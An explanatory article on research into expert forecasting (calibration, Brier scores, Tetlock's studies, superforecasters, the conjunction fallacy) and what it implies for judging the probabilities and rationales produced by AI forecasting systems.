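# What research on confident human experts implies for judging AI forecasts

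## What do confidence, calibration and accuracy mean in a forecast?

A forecast is a judgment about a future event. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested forecasts by asking people for probabilities and comparing them with what happened. Much of this work examines how often confident-sounding experts are right and why audiences believe them. The same questions now apply to AI forecasting systems, which are language models, usually with a search tool, that give a probability for a future event and often a written explanation of it (a rationale). These systems have nearly caught up with skilled people. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A language model writes fluently whether its probability is good or bad, so readers need a way to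 judge the forecast that doesn't depend on how well it reads.

Two forecasters are asked whether a country's central bank will cut its main interest rate before the end of June. The first writes a paragraph arguing that the bank has run out of room, the governor's last speech prepared the ground, industry is pleading for relief, and a cut is now a matter of timing, but gives no probability. The second writes "65%" and a dry list of reasons: the bank has cut at about half its meetings in similar conditions, inflation is slightly under target, two of nine committee members voted for a cut last time, and new wage figures come out before the meeting.

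The paragraph is more interesting to read, but neither text shows which forecaster is better. The outcome at the end of June will not show it either. If the bank holds its rate, the forecaster who said 65% can point out that such forecasts should fail about one time in three, and the paragraph's author can say that only the timing was wrong. A fair comparison needs many questions, a probability from each forecaster on every one, and an agreed way of deciding what happened. However well the paragraph's author may understand the bank, they cannot be included in the comparison because they gave no probability.

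### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Confidence in a forecast can mean several things. *Stated confidence* is the probability a forecaster gives or, for a quantity such as next year's inflation, the interval. *Assured wording* is language that sounds certain, whatever probability goes with it; hedges such as "probably" or "I am not sure" make it less assured. The *coherence of the story* is how well the reasons fit together. A coherent story can make the forecaster, as well as the reader, more confident. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage reprinted in Big Think's *Why Confidence Is Hazardous*, wrote that "confidence is a feeling, one determined mostly by the coherence of the story". Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from rival schools of research on intuition, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that this feeling is not a reliable sign that a judgment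 is accurate. They advised looking instead at how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn its regularities.

A forecaster can combine these in any way. They may write that a cut is certain but put it at 70% when pressed. They may also tell a coherent story about an outcome that has a one in ten chance.

Only confidence stated as a number can be scored directly. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 65% chance, roughly 65% of them should happen. A phrase like "a matter of timing" implies no such frequency, and assigning it a number would work only if it meant the same thing each time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found little such consistency in language models. Models of various sizes used the same hedge at substantially different levels of internal confidence from one set of questions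 to another.

Researchers can still measure how assured a text sounds, but this is only loosely tied to whether its answers are right. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to rate the decisiveness of each step in a model's written reasoning, from 0 for hesitant to 1 for certain, after checking that its ratings agreed well with people's. One small DeepSeek model solved 63% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems, with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On a much harder set of expert questions, it got only 6% right, but its average decisiveness was still 0.68.

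A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probability it assigns internally to its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with those internal probabilities. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues stress that the internal probability is not a true measure of what the model knows, and it can itself be badly calibrated. Both experiments used exam-style questions with known answers, so they don't show how much the measures differ in forecasts of real events, but they do show that one measure can't be inferred from another without checking.

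### When a question resolves

Scoring a forecast also requires an outcome that everyone accepts. A question *resolves* when someone compares what happened with criteria fixed in advance and records the answer. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, likens these criteria to a legal contract. It calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question because two careful readers could disagree about whether it had happened. It prefers to ask what score the country will get in a named report in a named year. The interest-rate question above would likewise need to specify the rate, the size of the cut, the source, and the day and hour of the deadline.

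A yes-or-no question on the platform normally resolves as Yes or No. It resolves as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and administrators annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Forecasters get no score in either case. For AI systems, when a question is asked matters as much as how its criteria are worded, because a model's training data may already contain the answer. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws its questions from prediction markets and public databases. Epoch AI notes that it avoids this problem by asking only about events whose outcomes are not yet known.

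### Calibration and discrimination

Once enough questions have resolved, a record of stated probabilities can be good in two ways. *Calibration* means that the probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. (Some papers call this "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving.) Judging either requires the *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before.

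The invented record below covers ten events, four of which happened. One forecaster knows only the base rate, so says 40% every time. The other makes a bold forecast for each event.

| Event | Happened? | Base-rate forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 95% |
| 3 | Yes | 40% | 95% |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | No | 40% | 95% |
| 6 | No | 40% | 5% |
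| 7 | No | 40% | 5% |
| 8 | No | 40% | 5% |
| 9 | No | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | No | 40% | 5% |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because events given 40% happened 40% of the time. But the forecasts are useless for telling one event from another, and anyone who knew the historical rate could have made them. The bold forecaster separates the events well: three of the four given 95% happened, and only one of the six given 5% did. But these probabilities were too extreme. On this record, they should have been about 75% and 17%.

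The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.24 and the bold one 0.18, so the bold one is more accurate. In this case, knowing something about the individual events helped accuracy more than modesty did. But one more event on the wrong side would have raised the bold forecaster's score to 0.27, worse than the base-rate forecaster's.

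Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way of splitting the score that shows where the points go:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. Both are zero for the base-rate forecaster. For the bold forecaster, discrimination lowers the score by 0.082 and miscalibration raises it by 0.024, which brings it from 0.24 to 0.18. (Merkle and Hartman add the error on "no" to the error on "yes", so their figures for this kind of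 question are twice as large.) If two forecasters have the same score on the same questions, therefore, neither can be better at both calibration and discrimination.

Accuracy in this sense is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds imagine someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not. This person is on the right side every time, yet their Brier score is 0.24, the same as for the forecaster who knew only the base rate. Unlike a count of right answers, the Brier score also gives forecasters their best result on average when they report what they really believe.

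Ten questions are far too few to judge a real person or system. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only 95% and 5% forecasts would still land on the wrong side at least twice in ten unrelated questions about 9% of the time. This table alone therefore can't show that the bold forecaster is overconfident, though two misses in every ten over several hundred questions would be strong evidence of it.

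### What counts as overconfidence

In everyday speech an overconfident person is one who thinks too much of themselves. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that psychologists had been using the word for three separate errors:

- *Overestimation* is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student believes they got five quiz questions right and got three.
- *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high. A student thinks their score was the best in the class, and half the class did better.
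- *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's belief is correct. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and an interval that the person is 90% sure contains it. The intervals come out too narrow.

That last error is large. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, give a slightly higher figure, as low as 50%, and describe the error as putting too much probability close to one's favoured answer.

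These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information. People who have just taken a test are unsure of their own score, so their guess falls closer to what they expected beforehand. They know even less about other people's scores, so their guesses about those fall closer still. After an unexpectedly hard test, they therefore guess too high for themselves and even higher for others. Overprecision is more consistent. Its extent depends on how the experimenter asks the question, but the opposite error is rare. An expert may therefore be humble about their standing in the profession and still give intervals half as wide as they should be.

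In forecasts, the error to watch for is overprecision. A forecaster is overconfident in this way if their probabilities are more extreme, or their intervals narrower, than their record supports. This depends on the numbers and the outcomes, not on tone, so a forecaster who gives probabilities can write timidly and still be overconfident, or write forcefully and be well calibrated.

### How an AI forecasting system arrives at its number

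AI forecasting systems are usually built around an ordinary commercial model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls the rest a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes one such process. The model receives a question and keeps a short record of its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the points still open. At each step it chooses an action, such as searching the web or reading a particular page, and then revises the record. It submits a probability after at most ten steps. The system runs this process five times from scratch and combines the answers, in the simplest version by averaging them.

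The system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also starts with several independent runs, because a single run may miss a key fact or use the wrong base rate. A supervising model then looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches further to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the combined probability away from 50%, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

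Murphy traces a model's forecasts on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one of the five runs, the forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after a first search suggested that attempts at renaming usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found that the US president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. When the model submitted its forecast, it dropped to 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which can take years to update. The model made this last change by combining two doubts it already had, without any new search result.

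The answer turned out to be No, and only this run's explanation, out of the five, identified the reason. The average of all five forecasts was 57%. Although averaging improved the system's results over hundreds of questions, it hurt them here. Both systems combine the probabilities arithmetically after the models have written their explanations, so the final figure may not be one that any explanation supports. If the system had published its best rationale beside the combined forecast, readers would have seen a sensible case for 28% next to a forecast of 57%.

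## How accurate were confident experts when someone kept score?

The best-known record of experts' stated probabilities comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting them in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants, who included political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts, earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They typically had a doctorate and an average of 12 years' experience in their field, according to the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. They knew that their scores would stay anonymous, so a bad forecast would not hurt their public reputation.

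### What the experts forecast

Most questions offered three possible outcomes, exactly one of which would come true. For example, a government could lose power, keep it or strengthen its position after the next election. An economy could grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

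Tetlock asked each expert about four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it, with about 17 topics per country on average. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes these details from the methodological appendix of Tetlock's book.

The appendix also explains why some accounts of the book mention about 28,000 forecasts and others 82,361. The larger figure counts every probability, and a question with three possible futures needed three of them. Dividing 82,361 by three gives almost exactly the 27,450 predictions that Publishers Weekly mentions in its notice of *Future Babble*, a popular book by the journalist Dan Gardner. The smaller figure, which counts answered questions, is the better guide to the amount of evidence, because three probabilities that must add up to 100% are not three separate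 forecasts. That is about 97 questions per expert.

### Experts against chance and simple rules

Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. The table below uses his conversion to put the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces into plainer units. The middle column shows calibration as the typical gap between the experts' probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. The last column shows discrimination as the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured, so higher is better.

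| Forecasts | Calibration gap | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| Own field, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Own field, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside own field, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside own field, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Specialist knowledge made very little difference to accuracy. Over a year or two, it helped experts slightly in distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Over longer periods, experts were a little better calibrated on countries they did not specialise in. In a passage quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock concluded that knowledge stops improving forecasts "disconcertingly quickly", and he saw no reason to think that leading scholars understand an emerging situation better than attentive newspaper readers do.

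The experts' errors were clearest when they were most certain. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure did not. These are errors of overprecision, like those of the bold forecaster in the invented record of ten events. In a later interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock named overconfidence as the major finding.

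The book is better known for comparing experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee. *Book Review* (2016) points out that no chimps took part. The "chimp" is a formula that gives every option the same probability, so it has no discrimination. The experts could partly distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, but they lost most of that advantage through poor calibration.

Tetlock also ran several statistical rules on the same questions. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, lists the results on a combined scale on which higher is better:

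| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of the trend in each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the trend in each case | 0.025 |
| Human experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the years being forecast | 0.00 |
| Equal probabilities (the "chimp") | −0.01 |
| Recent base rates, narrower version | −0.025 |
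| Recent base rates, broader version | −0.045 |

The scale appears to be discrimination minus miscalibration, since subtracting the experts' miscalibration score from their discrimination score gives a result very close to zero. If so, the experts' advantage over the chimp was about 0.01 on a Brier score. They also beat both rules that used only the base rates of the recent past, which retellings of the book seldom mention. But they lost to rules that predicted each country's recent trend would continue, and lost badly to the more elaborate models. Those models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

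Tetlock also gave the questions to Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without specialist knowledge. They did far worse than any of the experts, and *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* calls their performance "truly woeful". The experts therefore knew something that helped them forecast, even if specialists in a region knew little more of use about it than specialists in other regions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and they deny that the project found experts to be no better than chimps.

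### Hedgehogs and foxes

Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right politics did not distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The clearest difference was in how the experts reasoned. Tetlock called the two groups *hedgehogs* and *foxes*, after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and work within one tradition, extending its central idea to every problem. Foxes "know many little things" and borrow from several traditions, accepting that some of what they borrow will conflict.

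Tetlock used a questionnaire about the experts' way of thinking to place them between these poles. He asked them, for example, whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock, and which of Berlin's animals they resembled. He then derived a single scale using factor analysis, a technique for finding answers that tend to go together. The scale is continuous, and "hedgehog" and "fox" are names for its two halves. In the online magazine Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock describe the groups as overlapping.

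On the combined scale in the table, foxes scored 0.015, which was better than the chimp but worse than simple extrapolation. Hedgehogs scored −0.025, worse than the chimp. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination, so their advantage didn't come only from avoiding extreme probabilities. Foxes also forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. This may be because a hedgehog who knows a country well has more material to support the big idea. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs also predicted too much change.

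Foxes also learned more from surprises than hedgehogs did. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely various outcomes would be if their view of a situation were right, and how likely if a rival view were right. These answers can be used with Bayes' rule to calculate how much an expert should change their mind once the outcome is known. Foxes who had been surprised made about 59% of that change, and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their minds in the wrong direction.

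Averaging made the hedgehogs' forecasts much more accurate. The average of all their forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, which beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs hold different big ideas, so their largest errors are in different directions and partly cancel. Some AI forecasting systems average several runs for the same reason, but runs of one model may share the same errors, which averaging would not cancel.

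### How strong was the link between confidence, fame and error?

Popular accounts present these differences as almost a general rule. Slee (2011), in *An Uncertain World 1*, quotes Gardner's version, in which the more accurate experts "tended to be much less confident that they were right". The publisher's description of *Future Babble* goes further, saying that the more famous pundits are, the more likely they are to be right only as often as a stopped watch. Tetlock encouraged this reading in his own first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, which refers to a "perversely inverse relationship" between the signs of good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits.

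The correlations in the book are more modest. On page 63, Tetlock reports that more "balanced" experts, who tended to put arguments in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less prominent (r = .28). Balance accounts for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence. If the traits follow a bell curve, the more balanced of two randomly chosen experts would be the less overconfident about 62% of the time and the less prominent about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

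Neither figure is a correlation with accuracy. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports only a mild negative link between fame and accuracy, among a set of background factors that produced no statistically significant correlations. Tetlock did find that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". He says that overconfident experts may make better quotations and may also be keener to be quoted.

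These results are averages over a few hundred people. Correlations of this size are useful for deciding which groups to watch, but they are a poor basis for dismissing one forecaster. A television pundit who sounds certain may be one of the many exceptions, and a cautious academic may be badly calibrated. A forecaster's past forecasts, where available, are a better guide.

### Were the questions fair to the experts?

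The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought it underestimated experts. He wrote on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", with chimps standing for random guessing. Tetlock deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", which any informed person could answer. The answer options also helped random guessing by excluding absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing by a million per cent.

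On a three-option question with an obvious answer, an expert who gives that answer a 98% probability gets a Brier score of almost zero, while the chimp, which gives each option a third, gets 0.22. If one question in ten had been this easy, the experts' average lead over the chimp would have grown from about 0.01 to about 0.03. The size of that lead therefore depends heavily on which questions Tetlock chose, and a different choice could have made experts look impressive.

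The objection applies less to the comparison with statistical rules, because extrapolation faced the same hard questions with the same options and still beat the experts. For this reason, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, which accepts much of Caplan's critique, argues that experts should be compared with simple extrapolation, not the chimp. It also partly excuses the experts because they were filling in a long survey with nothing at stake and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads.

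Another difficulty is that Tetlock mostly compared experts with other experts. Nearly everyone in the sample was highly educated and followed the news closely. When people in a group differ little in knowledge, knowledge can't explain much of the variation in their accuracy, just as height does little to predict who scores most among professional basketball players. The undergraduates' results suggest that knowledge would have mattered far more in a broader sample.

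In *Judging Judgment*, part of a 2010 symposium on the book, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds forecasting models, cites hundreds of real-time forecasts in peer-reviewed work as evidence that some models can predict complex political events reliably. If that is right, the experts' poor results reflect their methods more than the unpredictability of politics. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs. Tetlock and Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book and the symposium had already considered each of his defences. Tetlock had rescored the forecasts several times to allow for hedgehogs' excuses, and no adjustment closed the gap with foxes.

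Tetlock's later work accepts part of the criticism about the choice of questions. Tetlock and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that a fair test needs questions of medium difficulty. Predicting who will be US president in 25 years is too hard for anyone, while seeing that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear weapon takes no expertise. They re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so they present the result as a reason for further studies. It shows that the value of expertise can vary by subject, which a single average for all experts hides.

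### The Good Judgment Project

*Expert Political Judgment* measured how well people forecast without help, and the next large study tested whether they could improve. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world politics. One question, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions closed between a month and a year after they opened, and the organisers looked for questions with a sensible answer between 10% and 90%. Forecasters could update their probabilities as news came in, and Brier scores determined the ranking.

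Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the team's combined forecasts beat the control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the team's success to finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, gathering the best into elite teams, and combining forecasts with better algorithms.

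The project randomly assigned people to some of these conditions, so the effects of training and teamwork do not merely reflect who volunteered for them. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Over four years, it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Working in a team helped more. A Cato Institute review quotes Tetlock and Gardner's finding that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, apparently because members shared information and questioned one another's reasons.

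The *superforecasters* were the top 2% or so of each year's participants, and the project put them in teams together the following year. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have lost it if they had earned it by luck. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on questions and changed their forecasts more often. Few of the best were specialists. The superforecaster Doug Lorch, for example, was a former IBM programmer with no particular expertise in international affairs. His Brier score over about 104 questions was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is 0.11 on the scale used for the base-rate and bold forecasters.

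Superforecasters could also predict further ahead. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from an unpublished project report that shows how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% at different times before a question closed. About 375 days out, ordinary participants did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. These results can't be compared directly with those of Tetlock's earlier experts, whose questions usually ran for years and who answered without training, teams or regular scores.

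The project's most famous victory was over professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. People usually credit superforecasters with the win. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, did so at first, then changed "superforecasters" to the project's "best-performing aggregation method". The correction matters because the project's algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, on the theory that each forecaster had only part of the available information and so stayed too close to 50%. Comparing its output with a less refined combination of the analysts' forecasts tests the algorithms as well as the people. Claims that an AI forecasting system has beaten "the human crowd" need the same check, since the result can depend on the method used to combine the crowd's forecasts.

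In this setting, confidence roughly matched accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) followed thousands of the project's forecasters over three years and found them overconfident by only about three percentage points. Their overconfidence was greatest in their most confident forecasts, and training reduced it. Severe overconfidence is therefore not inevitable when people answer questions about politics.

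### Which professions learn how often they are right?

Unlike most pundits, the tournament's forecasters answered clear questions with numbers and were scored within months. Tetlock and colleagues consider such feedback critical for turning professional knowledge into accurate probabilities. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities, also imply that accuracy should depend on feedback. Results from three professions in which researchers have compared experts' probabilities or intervals with outcomes fit this expectation fairly well.

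| Profession | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Chance of rain | Rain fell about as often as they said |
| Physicians | About 90% chance of pneumonia | Fewer than 20% of the patients had it |
| Finance chiefs | 80% interval for stock-market returns | The interval contained the return 36% of the time |

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) compared four years of rain forecasts by Chicago weather forecasters with the actual weather. The forecast probabilities closely matched how often it rained, across almost the whole range of probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns by the next day whether it rained, makes another forecast that afternoon, and accumulates thousands of comparable cases over a career. Forecasters also start from good base rates and the output of computer models, so feedback doesn't fully explain their accuracy.

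Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) studied physicians who estimated the probability of pneumonia in patients with a cough before a chest X-ray showed whether they had it. The estimates showed some discrimination, rising with the real risk, but were far too high. Outside such a study, a physician may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia, because the patient recovers at home or the treatment works whatever the illness was. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians have reason to err high, and some of what looks like overconfidence may be caution.

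*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyzes more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns, collected from senior financial executives over ten years. Each executive gave a low figure and a high one, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below the first and a 10% chance that it would exceed the second. The return should have fallen between them 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time. The executives do get feedback on the market, but slowly, and few of them probably kept their old forecasts to check. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same outcome, so the 13,000 forecasts amount to about 40 partly overlapping tests, and the 2008 crash weighs heavily among them. The 36% is therefore less precise than the sample size suggests, but the shortfall is too large to attribute to one bad year.

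The three groups also differ in how predictable their subjects are, as well as in the feedback they get. Rain is easier to predict a day ahead than the stock market is a year ahead, and a person can be well calibrated about something unpredictable only by giving very wide intervals, which may look like ignorance to an employer. Still, a job title is weak evidence of calibration. It is more useful to know whether the forecaster has made many similar numerical forecasts and seen how they turned out.

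### Superforecasters and specialists on the same questions

The Good Judgment Project's results might suggest that generalists with good habits will always beat specialists, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave them a chance to do so. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast threats to humanity over periods as long as a century, debated their forecasts in teams, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

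Nobody can score the long-term forecasts yet, but 38 shorter-term questions had resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these, and both groups did substantially better than educated members of the public. With only 38 questions, some on closely related subjects, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference between superforecasters and experts. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that superforecasters are better across the board. The public's lower accuracy is consistent with Tetlock's results for undergraduates, who also did worse than informed forecasters.

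Both groups also overestimated how fast climate technology would improve and underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The domain experts put the chance at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. One surprise can't show that a 2.3% forecast was unreasonable, but the forecasts about AI repeatedly underestimated progress. The superforecasters made this error despite their strong record on elections and wars, and specialist knowledge only partly helped the experts avoid it.

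## Do a good story and assured wording go with a better forecast?

Readers usually have only the text of a forecast, not the forecaster's record, and a detailed story told with assurance tends to impress them. Yet each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Assured wording is harder to interpret, because what it indicates depends on whose forecasts the reader compares.

### Why detail persuades

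The *conjunction rule* of probability is that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. For example, the central bank may cut its interest rate before the end of June. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new wage figures will be weak, and the bank is 90% likely to cut if they are weak and 40% likely to cut if they are not.

Chance of a cut = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%

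Chance of weak wage figures and a cut = 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

"Weak wage figures will push the bank into a cut" is a better story than "the bank will cut" because it gives a reason, but it is less likely to come true because it excludes cuts made for other reasons. If that story has a 45% chance of coming true, and the governor hints at the cut in a speech in 60% of such cases, adding the hint to the story lowers the probability to 27%. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a one in three chance of coming true in full.

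People often judge a longer story to be more likely, an error that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They tested for it at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants who were mostly professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The forecasters therefore rated a suspension with an invasion as more than three times as likely as a suspension under any circumstances. They made a smaller error of this kind about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they rated at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

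Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion may also have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and the longer question improved their thinking. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination like this, but they object to using a scenario as the main tool for setting a probability. The two averages still can't both be right.

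The added detail is persuasive because it seems to cause the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the longer statement. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. In another experiment, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several such problems that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to the reader. Political commentators regularly supply motives of this kind.

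Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the wrong probability. Once a reader has imagined the weak wage figures, a cut seems 90% likely, and starting from 90% raises their estimate for the whole story above the correct 45%. The same habit makes plans look safer than they are. A plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which is easy to picture, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

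People are less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one; 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked how many men out of 100 instead, only 25% made this error, and the rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of the interest-rate story could ask in how many of 100 similar years the bank would cut rates for any reason, and in how many the whole story would come true.

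Detail can still make a forecast more useful. Tversky and Kahneman point out that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", even though it is more likely to be wrong. A forecaster can be as specific as they like, provided they lower their probability with each detail they add.

### More material and more confidence

More information about a case can mislead the forecaster as well as the reader. In an experiment the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1965, eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read about a real man's life in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right.

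After the first instalment, only a few sentences long, they got 26% of the questions right and expected to get 33%. After the last, they got 28% right and expected to get 53%. With the extra reading, they answered about half a question more correctly, but expected to get almost five more right.

Oskamp's experiment doesn't show that research is useless, because he used a single case and his questions may have been nearly impossible to answer from the file. The Good Judgment Project's more accurate forecasters spent longer on their questions. But Oskamp's readers felt better informed whether or not the new material was relevant to his questions. So the number of web pages an AI forecasting system has read is weak evidence that its forecast is good, unless someone checks what the pages contributed.

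### When every future seems likely

One common remedy for overconfidence is to imagine several futures. Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies for this purpose, and Tetlock tried the technique on his experts. According to Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), Tetlock had them imagine ways Canada might break up and ways Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158% on average.

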